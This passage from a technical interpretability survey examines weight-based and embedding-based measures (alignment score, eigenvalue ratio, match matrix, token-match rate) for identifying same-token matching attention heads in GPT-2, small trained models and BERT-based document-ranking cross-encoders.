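E[x^T W_QK y] = μ^T W_QK μ

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves trace(W_QK C), which is how much higher, on average, a token scores with itself than with an unrelated token. It equals the plain trace for every W_QK only if C is the identity matrix, meaning the entries of a token's vector all have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. If C is a multiple of the identity, the plain trace is still correct up to a constant factor.

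The alignment score can have the wrong sign when token variance differs between directions. For example, if W_QK is diagonal with entries 3 and −2, its trace is 1, so the alignment score is positive. But if tokens have variance 0.2 along the first axis and 1.8 along the second, then trace(W_QK C) = 0.6 − 3.6 = −3, so tokens score lower on average with themselves than with unrelated tokens.

One can correct the normalised form in the same way by applying it to C^(1/2) W_QK C^(1/2), where C^(1/2) is the matrix square root of C. The trace of this matrix is trace(W_QK C). In the example, the correction changes the normalised alignment from 0.20 to −0.71. However, C has to come from data, so the result no longer depends on the weights alone.

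Pan and colleagues considered a related problem called anisotropy, in which randomly chosen inputs have a positive average cosine similarity. They found it in all the vision transformers they examined. When they used this average as the baseline for the cosines between singular vectors, the heads appeared less biased towards similar tokens, but the general pattern remained. This baseline differs from the covariance correction. A large shared mean μ is enough to give inputs a high average similarity, but μ cancels in the derivation above, while an uneven C does not.

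### From self-scores to repeated tokens

Same-token matching compares two occurrences of a token, and their running vectors are rarely identical. Vast and colleagues account for this in their 2025 paper by splitting each running vector into three parts: one shared by all tokens of the search query or all tokens of the document, one with the token's own lexical or semantic information, and a remainder. They assume that the shared and token-specific parts account for almost all of the attention score, and use the alignment score to measure the token-specific part.

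With the mean set aside, two occurrences of a token can be split in a similar way into t + a and t + b, where t is the same for every occurrence and a and b depend on position and context. If these parts are uncorrelated, two occurrences of a token score higher than two unrelated tokens by an average of trace(W_QK C_t), so the covariance that matters is C_t, the covariance of t alone.

A head could therefore have a high trace because it compares positions instead of words. Li suggests that models with learned position vectors can form previous-token heads by matching the vectors of adjacent positions. Such a head would match similar vectors without responding to repeated words.

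In models with rotary position encoding, the plain trace applies only to distance zero. At distance Δ, the trace becomes

Σ_j [α_j cos(Δθ_j) + β_j sin(Δθ_j)]

The sum runs over the pairs of dimensions that the encoding rotates, θ_j is the rotation angle per position, and α_j and β_j come from the head's weights. The plain trace is the sum of the α_j. Pairs that rotate quickly may raise the score of the token itself but lower the score of a copy a few positions away.

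### How large a score has to be

The average advantage of a matching token is only meaningful relative to how much scores vary between unrelated tokens. If C is the identity and the mean is zero, the scores of unrelated pairs have a standard deviation of √(Σ_k s_k²). A matching token's average advantage, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

trace(W_QK) / √(Σ_k s_k²)

If all d_head singular values are equal, this is √d_head times the normalised alignment. In a GPT-2 small head, a normalised alignment of 0.3 would correspond to 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 standard deviations. That is a clear advantage over any one unrelated token, but the highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. To score higher than 1,000 unrelated tokens, the average matching token would need a normalised alignment of about 0.4. These figures are rough because real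 running vectors don't have identity covariance.

### The random baseline

A small positive score can also arise by chance. If the entries of W_Q and W_K are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ², the trace is a sum of d_head × d products, each with mean 0 and variance σ⁴. The trace therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation σ² √(d_head d).

The sum of the singular values follows from the shape of the matrices. If d is much larger than d_head, the rows of W_Q are nearly at right angles to each other and have a length of about σ√d. The same is true of W_K. W_QK then has d_head singular values of about σ² d each, which add up to about σ² d_head d. Normalised alignment therefore has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about

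σ² √(d_head d) / (σ² d_head d) = 1 / √(d_head d)

For GPT-2 small, the formula gives 1/√(64 × 768) ≈ 0.0045. The true figure is slightly higher because the singular values are not exactly equal. Among 144 random heads, a value above 0.02 or below −0.02 would be very unlikely. For Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives about 0.0007.

Trained heads have less even singular values than random ones, so Li uses a stricter comparison for related measures. It keeps a head's singular values and randomises only the directions. Under this baseline, each dot product u_k · v_k has mean 0 and variance 1/d, and the standard deviation of normalised alignment is

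√(Σ_k s_k²) / (√d Σ_k s_k)

With 64 equal singular values, this again gives 0.0045 for GPT-2 small. If a single mode dominates, it gives 1/√768 ≈ 0.036, eight times as much. The same normalised alignment can therefore be strong evidence of structure in one head but unremarkable in another.

Heads with one dominant mode appear to be rare. *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms* (O'Desky, 2026) estimates how many modes contribute substantially to each head's query-key matrix, using 9,512 heads from fourteen language models. The estimate is 1 for a single mode and d_head if all modes are equally strong. The median was 48.5, in models with d_head between 64 and 128, and fewer than 1% of heads had a value below 2.

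An alignment score well outside the random range can still be too small to matter. By the rough calculation above, a normalised alignment of 0.02 gives a matching token an advantage of only 0.16 standard deviations. The random baseline helps rule out chance, but the cut-off for classifying a head as a matching head needs a different justification.

### The eigenvalue ratio

Another way to summarise a head is to divide the sum of its eigenvalues by the sum of their magnitudes:

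eigenvalue ratio = Σ_i λ_i / Σ_i |λ_i|

Complex eigenvalues come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel, which makes the numerator real. It equals the trace, so the eigenvalue ratio and normalised alignment differ only in their denominators and always have the same sign. The eigenvalue magnitudes never add up to more than the singular values (Weyl's inequality), so the eigenvalue ratio is at least as far from zero.

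W has eigenvalues 3 and 1, so its eigenvalue ratio is 1, while its normalised alignment is 0.97. The matrix with rows (1, 4) and (0, 1), which gives the vector (1, −1) a score of −2 with itself, also has an eigenvalue ratio of 1, but its normalised alignment is only 2/√20 ≈ 0.45. The eigenvalue ratio can therefore be 1 even when there is a large mismatch between query and key directions.

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) used this ratio on a one-layer model with two heads that learned a symbolic version of the task about Mary and John, with six possible names. Adhikari applied the ratio to W_E^T W_QK W_E, where the columns of W_E are the token embeddings. Its entries are the scores between all pairs of tokens in the vocabulary, ignoring position.

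One head had a ratio of −0.06. Its main eigenvalues, about −5.2 and 2.3 ± 1.6i, sum to −0.6, and their magnitudes sum to 10.8. The other head had a ratio of −0.65, mostly because of an eigenvalue of about −17.5. Adhikari calls the ratio a "fraction of positive eigenvalues", but it ranges from −1 to 1 and is zero when positive and negative contributions balance.

Including the embeddings partly corrects for covariance, because

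trace(W_E^T W_QK W_E) = trace(W_QK W_E W_E^T)

and W_E W_E^T reflects how the embeddings vary. It also includes their mean, so one would need to subtract the average embedding first to get the covariance correction. Adhikari interprets the value of −0.65 as a strong suppressive effect. However, the model makes its prediction at a marker token that comes after the names, and in a one-layer model only that token's attention affects the prediction. How names score with themselves therefore doesn't explain which name the marker attends to.

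Li uses a version that is a true fraction, the share of total eigenvalue magnitude that belongs to positive eigenvalues. When all eigenvalues are real, the eigenvalue ratio is twice this share minus 1. Across the heads of GPT-2 small, the share correlated at 0.96 with a measure of how strongly token embeddings match themselves. This is good evidence that a summary of the weights also applies to actual tokens, although heads in later layers receive more than the original embeddings.

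### Symmetry is a different property

Subtracting the symmetric part from W_QK leaves a matrix with zeros on its diagonal, so W_QK and its symmetric part have the same trace. This makes it easy to confuse alignment with symmetry. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) defines a symmetry score that compares the sizes of the two parts:

symmetry score = (‖S‖² − ‖T‖²) / ‖W_QK‖²

S is the symmetric part, T is the antisymmetric part, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The symmetry score is 1 for a symmetric matrix and −1 for an antisymmetric one. It is 1 for both the identity and its negative, although the identity makes tokens attend to similar tokens and its negative makes them avoid similar tokens. The diagonal matrix with entries 3, −2 and −1 also has a symmetry score of 1, but its alignment is zero.

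O'Desky found that between 76% and 99% of trained heads, depending on the model, were more symmetric than the random baseline. This doesn't show that most heads match similar tokens, because a symmetric matrix can have a trace of either sign.

### Why eigenvalue signs cannot classify heads

The eigenvalues of the symmetric part are always real, and O'Desky proved that the number of positive ones is the same for almost every head, so the count rarely distinguishes one head from another. If the rows of W_Q and W_K are linearly independent of each other, the symmetric part has exactly d_head positive eigenvalues and d_head negative ones, and the rest are zero. In GPT-2 small, 64 are positive, 64 are negative and 640 are zero.

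The condition holds for almost all possible weights as long as d_head is at most half of d. All 9,512 heads that O'Desky checked had equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues. For GPT-2 small, the proof works as follows:

1. W_QK has rank at most 64, so it sends a space of at least 704 dimensions to zero. Every vector in this space has a score of zero with itself.
2. The eigenvectors of the symmetric part with positive eigenvalues span a space in which every nonzero vector has a positive score with itself. This space can't share a nonzero vector with the first one, so it has at most 768 − 704 = 64 dimensions. The same argument limits the number of negative eigenvalues to 64.
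3. If the 128 rows of W_Q and W_K are linearly independent, the symmetric part has rank 128. It must therefore have exactly 64 eigenvalues of each sign.

A single mode shows why even well-aligned directions produce a negative eigenvalue. Let the mode have strength s, and let t be the dot product of its two directions. Its symmetric part has the eigenvalues

s(1 + t)/2 and −s(1 − t)/2

The two eigenvalues sum to st, the mode's contribution to the trace. If t is 0.9, they are 0.95s and −0.05s, so the positive one is 19 times as large in magnitude. In a real head, the modes interact, so the eigenvalues don't separate into one pair per mode, but there are still as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones.

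The theorem undermines an earlier explanation of a "self-suppressing" head in GPT-2. In a 2025 blog post, Migliarini reported that 33 of 64 eigenvalues of the head's symmetric part were negative, and suggested that negative eigenvalues caused the suppression. O'Desky points out that Migliarini counted only the 64 largest in magnitude of the matrix's 128 nonzero eigenvalues. Of all 128, 64 are positive and 64 are negative, as they would be for a head that strongly favours matching tokens.

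The theorem also implies that a normalised alignment of exactly 1 isn't generic. A value of 1 requires every query direction to equal its key direction, which makes W_QK symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. Almost every GPT-2 small head has 64 negative eigenvalues, so its alignment can approach 1 but not reach it. The same applies to −1. The 2 by 2 identity matrix can reach 1 because the theorem doesn't apply when the head dimension equals the embedding dimension.

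A model can also have a normalised alignment of exactly 1 by design. *NoiseFormer* (2026) describes symmetric attention, in which a head uses the same weights for queries and keys, so W_QK equals W_Q^T W_Q and every u_k equals v_k. The theorem doesn't apply here either, because W_Q and W_K have identical rows. Even in such a head, a token will score higher with another token than with itself if the other token's key points in the same direction but is longer.

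The sizes of the eigenvalues can still distinguish heads, because the trace is the sum of the positive eigenvalues minus the total magnitude of the negative ones. O'Desky compared the sizes of the positive and negative eigenvalues and classified 57.4% of the 9,512 heads as leaning positive, 14.1% as leaning negative and 28.5% as roughly balanced. In most heads, the sorted magnitudes of the negative eigenvalues were nearly proportional to those of the positive ones. If they were exactly proportional, every head that leaned positive would also have a positive alignment score.

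## Tests on actual token embeddings

The alignment score treats every direction of the running vector equally, although tokens vary much more along some directions than others. A more direct test is to put every vocabulary token's vector on both the query and key sides of W_QK and check whether each token scores highest with itself.

### The match matrix

Let E be the matrix whose columns are the vectors of all tokens in the vocabulary. The match matrix is

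B = E^T W_QK E

Row i contains the scores that token i would give to every token, and the diagonal entry B_ii is its score with itself. In a toy example, M has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), and the vocabulary has two tokens, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). E is then the identity, so the match matrix is M. Token a scores 3 with itself and 0 with b, while b scores 5 with itself and 4 with a. In both rows, the largest entry is on the diagonal.

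The token-match rate is the share of tokens for which this happens:

token-match rate = (number of rows i in which B_ii is the largest entry) / (number of tokens)

The test compares scores only within a row, as the softmax does. GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens, so its match matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, but they don't need to be stored. One can compute each token's 64-entry query and key once, then go through the rows and record only the rank of the diagonal entry in each.

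For a head with independent, normally distributed random weights, the expected number of matching tokens is exactly one, however large the vocabulary. Each token's query points in a random direction relative to the key vectors. The key of token i has the highest score for such a query with probability p_i, and the expected number of matches is the sum of these probabilities, which is 1. The expected token-match rate for GPT-2 small is therefore 1/50,257, or about 0.002%.

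A high token-match rate requires strong alignment. The highest of 50,000 normally distributed scores is typically about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean. By the same rough calculation as for the alignment score, the average token in a GPT-2 small head would need a normalised alignment of about 4.2/8 ≈ 0.5 to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary. A real text contains far fewer distinct tokens, so a head can match tokens reliably with a token-match rate well below 1.

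GPT-2's vocabulary also contains many near-duplicates, such as the same word with and without a capital letter or a leading space. If "pier" scores slightly higher with "Pier" than with itself, the token-match rate falls as much as if "pier" scored highest with an unrelated word. The rank of the diagonal entry is more informative because it separates near misses from tokens that don't match at all.

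### Two counterexamples

The token-match rate and the alignment score can disagree in either direction.

Let W_QK be the identity, and let the vocabulary consist of (1, 0) and (2, 0). The normalised alignment is 1, the highest possible value. But the first token scores 1 with itself and 2 with the second token, so only the second token scores highest with itself, and the token-match rate is 0.5. Adding more tokens in the same direction would lower the rate further, because every token would score highest with the longest one.

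Let W_QK be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1, and let the tokens be (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The trace is zero, so the alignment is zero. But each token scores 1 with itself and −1 with the other, which gives a token-match rate of 1. The second axis cancels the first in the trace but doesn't affect the scores, because neither token has a component along it.

| W_QK | tokens | match matrix | normalised alignment | token-match rate |
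|---|---|---|---|---|
| identity | (1, 0) and (2, 0) | rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) | 1 | 0.5 |
| diagonal 1, −1 | (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

Correcting the alignment score for covariance removes the second disagreement. The first remains because the vectors differ in length. If all vectors had the same length and W_QK were the identity, every distinct token would score highest with itself.

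Layer normalisation makes the lengths of GPT-2's token embeddings nearly equal. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found that the variance of these lengths falls from 0.19 to 0.00. Rarer tokens tend to have embeddings whose entries vary more (the rank correlation between a token's frequency and this variance is −0.63). A match matrix built from unnormalised embeddings could therefore favour rare tokens as keys for reasons that don't apply in the running model.

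However, normalisation wouldn't produce a match in the toy example. It would turn (1, 0) and (2, 0) into the same vector, so the head could no longer distinguish the two tokens.

### Other ways to score the diagonal

The token-match rate ignores how much higher a token scores with itself than with other tokens. For example, suppose W_QK is the 2 by 2 identity and 50,257 token embeddings lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Each token scores 1 with itself and less with every other token, so the token-match rate is 1. But each token's score with its nearest neighbours is only about eight billionths lower, so the softmax would give them practically the same attention weight as the token itself.

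A score based on attention weights takes the margin into account. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Buffer Mechanism for Multi-Step Information Reasoning in Language Models*, draw n tokens, compute their match matrix and apply the softmax to each row. Their matching score is the average weight on the diagonal:

matching score = (1/n) E[trace(softmax(B))]

Here E is the average over many draws. The matching score depends on n, the number of tokens. If every token scores 2 points higher with itself than with any other, the matching score is e² / (e² + n − 1), which is 0.38 for 13 tokens but less than 0.01 for 1,000. The token-match rate is 1 in both cases. Larger weights also raise the matching score when each token already scores highest with itself. The published formula omits the division by √d_head that the model applies to its scores.

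One can also look for a diagonal in the weights themselves, without inserting any tokens. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, define a diagonal score for a d by d matrix A:

diagonal score = (average of A_ii − average of all A_ij) / (standard deviation of all A_ij)

This is closely related to the alignment score. When the entries of A average roughly zero, their standard deviation is √(Σ_k s_k²) / d, where the s_k are the singular values of A. The average diagonal entry is trace(A) / d, so

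diagonal score ≈ trace(A) / √(Σ_k s_k²)

This is the same ratio as a matching token's average advantage in standard deviations, so the diagonal score has the same weakness as the trace when token vectors vary unevenly. The diagonal score of a 64 by 64 identity matrix is about 7.9.

Wang and colleagues use a similar measure, the kernel score, which divides the average diagonal entry by the average of all entries. It is less reliable because the denominator can be close to zero or negative. The matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2) has a kernel score of 4. Replacing each −1 with −2.1 makes the diagonal stand out more, but changes the score to −40.

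### Which vectors to use

A match matrix describes a head's behaviour only if its vectors resemble those the head receives. Token embeddings are the obvious choice for heads in the first layer.

In later layers of GPT-2 small, the output of the first feed-forward layer (the multi-layer perceptron in layer 0) is a better choice than the original token embedding. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) pass each token's embedding through that layer without attention to other tokens, and call the output the token's effective embedding. To justify this, they removed the original embedding from the running vector just after the first feed-forward layer. GPT-2's average loss (prediction error) across 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, which suggests that the later layers rely little on the original embedding.

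The query and key sides can also need different vectors. The query side might contain a prediction of the next token, while the key side contains a token that has already occurred. The match matrix then becomes

B = X^T W_QK Y

where column i of X and column i of Y represent the same token in two different forms.

Induction heads match a token in its ordinary form with the form written by a previous-token head. If P is the output-value matrix of the previous-token head, it writes token y as Py, and the induction head's match matrix is

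B = E^T W_QK P E

The corresponding alignment score is trace(W_QK P), which can be large even if trace(W_QK) is zero.

### A head that matches predictions with tokens

In 2023, McDougall and colleagues applied the test to head 10,7 of GPT-2 small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because that word is already in the text. Head 10,7 attends from "and" to the earlier "love" and lowers the probability of "love", which leaves more probability for the correct word, "war". The researchers call this copy suppression.

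For the query side, they used unembedding vectors, which the model compares with its final running vector to score each possible next token. A running vector that points along the unembedding of "love" is in effect a prediction of "love". For the key side, they used effective embeddings. They scaled all vectors to the same length to imitate layer normalisation, and left out the biases, which made little difference.

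The diagonal entry was the largest in 95.72% of rows. That is about 48,100 tokens, compared with one expected by chance.

GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embeddings and unembeddings, so the head might simply give high scores to similar vectors. To check this, McDougall and colleagues used effective embeddings on both the query and key sides. The match became much weaker, which is evidence that head 10,7 compares a predicted token with a token in the text. This isn't same-token matching in the strict sense, because the token at the query position is "and", and the diagonal appears only when the query side contains the prediction.

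Other heads gave different results with the same sets of vectors. For the heads that copy names in the task about Mary and John, the median rank of the diagonal entry was 561 or worse whichever vectors McDougall and colleagues used. Head 3,0, which attends to duplicate tokens, matched much better with effective embeddings on the query side. A low token-match rate with one set of vectors is therefore weak evidence that a head doesn't match tokens.

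They also ran the test on all heads of GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the model. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that most strongly opposed the correct name in the name task. The test can therefore identify candidates in a model whose heads nobody has studied individually.

The 95.72% figure applies to idealised vectors, and real running vectors contain much more. McDougall and colleagues measured the difference on the 5% of predictions where head 10,7 helped most. In each text, they took the two tokens the head attended to most, excluding the start marker, and kept only the part of their key-side vectors along the effective embedding. The median change in attention weight was −0.09, a large drop given an average weight of 0.21.

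A better substitute was the running vector that a token has just before layer 10 when all earlier heads can attend only to that token and the marker at the beginning. This reduced the median change to −0.06. Reducing the query side to the unembedding direction also lowered attention in many cases, so the head uses information that the match matrix leaves out.

A further experiment recomputed all of head 10,7's attention using only the unembedding directions of the tokens in the text. This preserved 25% of the head's effect on GPT-2's predictions. The proportion rose to 61% when the experiment also included the directions of closely related tokens, such as plurals and capitalised forms, and fitted a scale and an offset for each token. The head therefore seems to do some semantic matching as well, which a test of the diagonal can't detect.

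### Matching through a previous-token head

Song and colleagues tracked how an induction head formed during training. Their model had two attention layers with one head each and no feed-forward layers. It learned to continue repeated segments in random sequences, using a vocabulary of 64 tokens and running vectors of 64 entries. The repeated segments were 10 to 19 tokens long in training and 25 in the harder test. Unlike training, the harder test also drew all tokens with equal probability.

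They measured matching through the first head, using the product W_QK P. Their token-matching ratio is the token-match rate for this product, except that the formula, as printed, compares each token only with itself and the tokens before it in the vocabulary list. This makes the test easier, since random weights would score about 0.07 on average instead of 1/64 ≈ 0.02.

Around training step 2,000, the model's errors fell sharply on both the ordinary and the harder test, and the diagonal score of W_QK P rose abruptly. After training, the first head attended to the previous position even in sequences of completely random tokens, and the second head matched the current token with the token that the first head had carried forward.

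Two variations support the connection between matching and copying. A model with only one layer learned which tokens were common but not how to copy. When Song and colleagues drew all repeated segments from a pool of 100, the two-layer model memorised them and failed the harder test. Its matching measures also developed very differently.

The paper's other measure, the subspace matching score, uses singular vectors. It compares the 10 strongest key directions of the second head's W_QK with the 10 strongest directions in which the first head writes. If these are the columns of V and U, respectively, the score is the largest singular value of V^T U, which is the cosine between the closest pair of directions in the two subspaces.

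This score needs a baseline because two random 10-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space already contain a pair of directions with a cosine of around 0.7. Song and colleagues also averaged over all 10 dimensions, which gives only about 0.4 for random subspaces, and found a similar rise during training.

The subspace matching score measures whether information can pass between the heads, but even a perfect score doesn't establish that tokens match themselves. If W_QK P were the negative identity, the second head could read everything the first head wrote, but each token would score lowest with its own copy. Determining whether the information produces a match requires the match matrix or the diagonal score.

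Song and colleagues used rotary position encoding in their experimental model and set the distance between tokens to zero for the main results. They repeated the measurements at distances of 5, 10, 15 and 20 and found no significant differences. This suggests that the choice of distance matters little in this small model, but a pretrained model has many more heads, and these may depend on distance in other ways.

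They then examined GPT-2 and a range of larger language models. In each model, they ranked the heads by how strongly each head behaved as a previous-token head or an induction head on repeated random sequences. Pairs drawn from the top ten of each type had higher diagonal and subspace matching scores than random pairs of heads.

To test whether the matching matters, they swapped the query-key matrices among the induction heads. This changed the probability of the correct next token only mildly, but using query-key matrices from other heads lowered it substantially. The induction heads thus appear to read from a common subspace that several previous-token heads write to.

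Further edits to a quarter of all heads support this. Song and colleagues estimated the common subspace from the strongest key directions of the induction heads, using 50 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Removing these dimensions from the attention calculation greatly reduced copying accuracy, while keeping only them reduced it mildly. However, they had first screened the heads by diagonal score, which left an average of nine previous-token heads and seven induction heads. The results therefore provide little evidence about induction heads with low diagonal scores.

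### Matching in multi-step reasoning

Wang and colleagues introduced the name "match matrix" in their 2024 paper, for a task that requires two matches in a row. The model receives pairs of tokens in any order, such as "a b" and "b c", followed by a starting token. If the starting token is a, the answer after two steps is c. A trained model with three layers and one head per layer solves the task as follows:

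1. In the first layer, the second token of each pair attends to the first. The position of b then contains b and P_1 a, where P_1 is the first head's output-value matrix.
2. In the second layer, the last position contains a. It matches P_1 a and copies b, which adds P_2 b to the last position.
3. In the third layer, P_2 b at the last position matches P_1 b in the pair "b c", and the head copies c.

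The third layer has to match two forms of b, neither of which is the ordinary embedding. Its match matrix is

B = E^T P_2^T W_QK P_1 E

The match matrix for the second layer has no P_2 because the query contains a in its ordinary form. Wang and colleagues call E^T E the kernel and argue that it should be close to the identity matrix.

The kernel can't be very close to the identity matrix. The running vectors have 400 entries and the head has only 64 dimensions, so the kernel has rank at most 64, while the identity has rank 400. But matching doesn't require the full identity. If the kernel simply keeps 64 of the 400 dimensions, a random vector of length 1 scores about 0.16 with itself. Its scores with other random vectors have a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the token still stands out by eight standard deviations.

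A kernel like this would also match tokens absent from training, because it works for any random vector, and untrained embeddings stay close to their random starting values. Wang and colleagues tested this by training on tokens numbered 20 to 100 and adding one token from outside that range to each test sequence. The model answered over 82% of these correctly, compared with 100% for familiar tokens. The match matrix had a visible diagonal for the unfamiliar tokens too. During training, the matching and kernel scores rose with accuracy.

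The formula above leaves out the feed-forward layers, which change the vectors between one head and the next. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues applied the trained feed-forward layers to the vectors on each side before computing the scores. The diagonal remained in most cases, including for unfamiliar tokens.

They went on to promote matching directly. With only 30,000 training examples, the three-layer model failed to learn the two-step task. They then added αZ to W_QK in the second layer and βZ^T to the output-value matrix of the first, where Z is a fixed random matrix and the model learns the numbers α and β. They made similar additions in the other layers. The additions contribute

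αβ ZZ^T

to the second layer's kernel, and for a suitably scaled random matrix, ZZ^T is close to the identity. The change should therefore help if α and β have the same sign. This is what they found, and starting with α = 0 helped as well. Adding multiples of the identity instead of Z had no effect, which they attribute to interference between the copied token and the token already at that position.

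There is much less evidence for large pretrained models. The October 2024 version of the paper gives no threshold for a high matching score, and it computes the match matrix only for small models trained on the symbolic task. In an experiment with GPT-2 small, the random-matrix method reduced the training needed for a set of logic questions by 75%. But that experiment measured accuracy, so it doesn't show that GPT-2's heads had learned to match tokens.

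Even in the symbolic task, models don't always match token identities. Wang and colleagues observed that when a four-layer model had to complete four steps, only one layer compared tokens by value. Later layers compared the positions the tokens had come from, which allowed the model to complete more than one step per layer. A match matrix built from token embeddings would miss this kind of matching.

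In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a theory on this work. They assume that a position can receive information from any earlier position that shares a token with it, and calculate how many steps a model with L attention layers could complete in a single pass. The limit lies between 2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1)/2, depending on the order of the pairs. For three layers, that is three or four steps. Because the theory assumes same-token matching, it doesn't test whether a particular head does it.

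### Tokens and positions in GPT-2's first layer

First-layer heads are the cleanest setting for a match matrix because one can write out their entire input. Kamoda and colleagues (2025) split the first layer's attention scores in GPT-2 small into separate contributions from tokens and positions.

Let e_i be the embedding of the token at position i, p_i the embedding of the position itself, and σ_i the factor by which layer normalisation divides their sum. After folding the rest of the normalisation into the weights, the score of position i attending to position j is

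(e_i + p_i)^T W_QK (e_j + p_j) / (σ_i σ_j) + b^T (e_j + p_j) / σ_j

where b comes from the query bias. The key bias drops out because it adds the same number to all of a query's scores. Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms:

| term | depends on |
|---|---|
| e_i^T W_QK e_j / (σ_i σ_j) | both tokens |
| p_i^T W_QK p_j / (σ_i σ_j) | both positions |
| e_i^T W_QK p_j / (σ_i σ_j) | query token and key position |
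| p_i^T W_QK e_j / (σ_i σ_j) | query position and key token |
| b^T e_j / σ_j | key token alone |
| b^T p_j / σ_j | key position alone |

The token–token term is the match matrix with layer normalisation included, though the factors σ_i and σ_j also depend slightly on position. Kamoda and colleagues plotted this term for randomly sampled tokens in all 12 heads. Some heads had a clear diagonal and others had none.

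Head 0,1 had a clear diagonal, with scores from −47 to 127. Head 0,7 had no diagonal, and its scores ranged from −35 to 31. Its highest scores linked pieces of words and names. For the query "iens", the two highest-scoring keys in the whole vocabulary were "sap" (with a leading space) and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For the query "Korea", the highest-scoring key was "North".

To compare all 12 heads, they tested how well the token–token term identifies pairs of tokens that are often adjacent in a large collection of web text. On their scale, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Head 0,7 scored 0.88 and head 0,1 scored 0.40. Head 0,5, the strongest duplicate-token head in the tests by Yamagiwa and colleagues, scored lowest at 0.29. This makes sense because a head that favours identical tokens has to give lower scores to the different tokens that make up a word.

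The other terms can change which key scores highest for a query. A term that depends only on the key token adds the same amount to a whole column of the match matrix, so a token with a large value can score highest even for unrelated queries. In head 0,7, this term had a rank correlation of −0.68 with token frequency, so rarer tokens tended to receive a larger boost regardless of the query. In head 0,1, the correlation was −0.31.

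Attention also depends on position, and the position-only terms favour nearby tokens. A distant copy can therefore get less attention than a closer token with a lower token–token score. Kamoda and colleagues removed one term at a time and measured the change in attention weights. Removing the token–token term, the key-token term or either position-only term had a larger effect than removing either of the two terms that mix tokens and positions.

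Kamoda and colleagues also compared their calculations with attention on real text at position 500. The position terms alone gave a good approximation of where head 0,7 attended, but not of where head 0,1 did. They attribute this difference to the token–token term. In head 0,1, the token–token scores covered a range of more than 170 points, while the scores between positions covered about 40.

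## Matching heads in document-ranking models

A document that contains the words of a search query is more likely to answer it, so token matching is useful in search engines. Many search engines first retrieve candidates with a fast method such as BM25, a formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. A slower model then ranks the candidates. One such model is the cross-encoder, which takes the search query and one document together and returns a relevance score.

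The input sequence consists of a classification token, the search query, a separator, the document and another separator. BERT, the 2018 Google language model behind many cross-encoders, has no causal mask, so every token can attend to tokens on both sides. After the last layer, a small network turns the classification token's running vector into the relevance score.

Here, "query" can mean the search query, which is a piece of text, or the query side of a head, which belongs to whichever token is attending. When a document token attends to a word in the search query, the document token is on the query side.

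### Models and documents

In their 2025 workshop paper, Vast and colleagues studied MonoBERT, a cross-encoder built on BERT. Their 2026 study compares three models:

| model | layers | heads per layer | entries in the running vector | parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 12 | 12 | 384 | 33 million |
| MonoBERT-base | 12 | 12 | 768 | 110 million |
| MonoBERT-large | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 340 million |

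MiniLM was first trained to imitate another model's attention patterns, while the two MonoBERT models started from BERT's ordinary training on text. MonoBERT-base has the same depth as MiniLM and the same kind of early training as MonoBERT-large, which helps to separate the effects of depth and early training.

All three models learned document ranking from MS MARCO, a large web search collection. Vast and colleagues tested them in-domain on 226 queries from related evaluations held between 2019 and 2022, and out-of-domain on six other collections covering finance, biomedicine, Covid-19, news and general questions.

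For each search query, the study compared relevant documents with two kinds of non-relevant document. Easy negatives are random documents. Hard negatives are documents that a search engine retrieved but that don't answer the query, so they often contain words from the query. The attention analysis included only documents for which the model agreed with the human label, so the results describe how heads behave when the model is right.

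### Identifying matching heads from attention

Let p_ij be the attention weight that token i of the search query gives to token j of the document. The first measure takes the largest weight for each search-query token and averages over the n tokens of the search query:

maximum attention = (1/n) Σ_i max_j p_ij

The second measure is the entropy, −Σ_j p_ij log p_ij, summed over the search-query tokens. It is low if each search-query token attends mostly to a few document tokens. The third is the share of attention to the document that goes to tokens identical to the one attending. Vast and colleagues also computed all three measures for document tokens attending to the search query.

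Entropy alone can't identify matching. If a token puts 0.8 of its attention on one document token and the rest on a separator, the entropy over the document is 0.18. Spreading the 0.8 evenly over 100 document tokens raises it to 3.9. But if the token spreads only 0.01 over those 100 tokens, the entropy is 0.09, the lowest of the three, even though the head nearly ignores the document. This case matters because BERT heads often put their weight on separators when their function doesn't apply.

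Vast and colleagues therefore look for heads with higher maximum attention and lower entropy when the document is relevant. If the share of attention to identical tokens also rises, they interpret the head as doing same-token matching. Otherwise, they suggest that it does semantic matching.

Relevant documents contain more of the search words than random documents do, so the share of attention that goes to identical tokens could rise even in a head that spreads its attention evenly. Hard negatives are a stricter comparison because they also contain many of these words.

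### Heads and layers

The following heads stood out in the comparison with easy negatives:

| model | layers with matching heads | examples of same-token matching | examples of possible semantic matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | almost all from 1 to 10 | 4,9 and 7,9 | 9,2 |
| MonoBERT-base | almost all from 1 to 10 | 3,0 and 4,3 | 8,2 and 9,9 |
| MonoBERT-large | mostly 9 to 23 | 11,13 and 15,13 | 15,9 and 17,9 |

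Semantic matching tends to occur in later layers than same-token matching, but the two overlap. Layer 15 of MonoBERT-large contains an example of each, and the model's same-token heads are already in its middle or second half.

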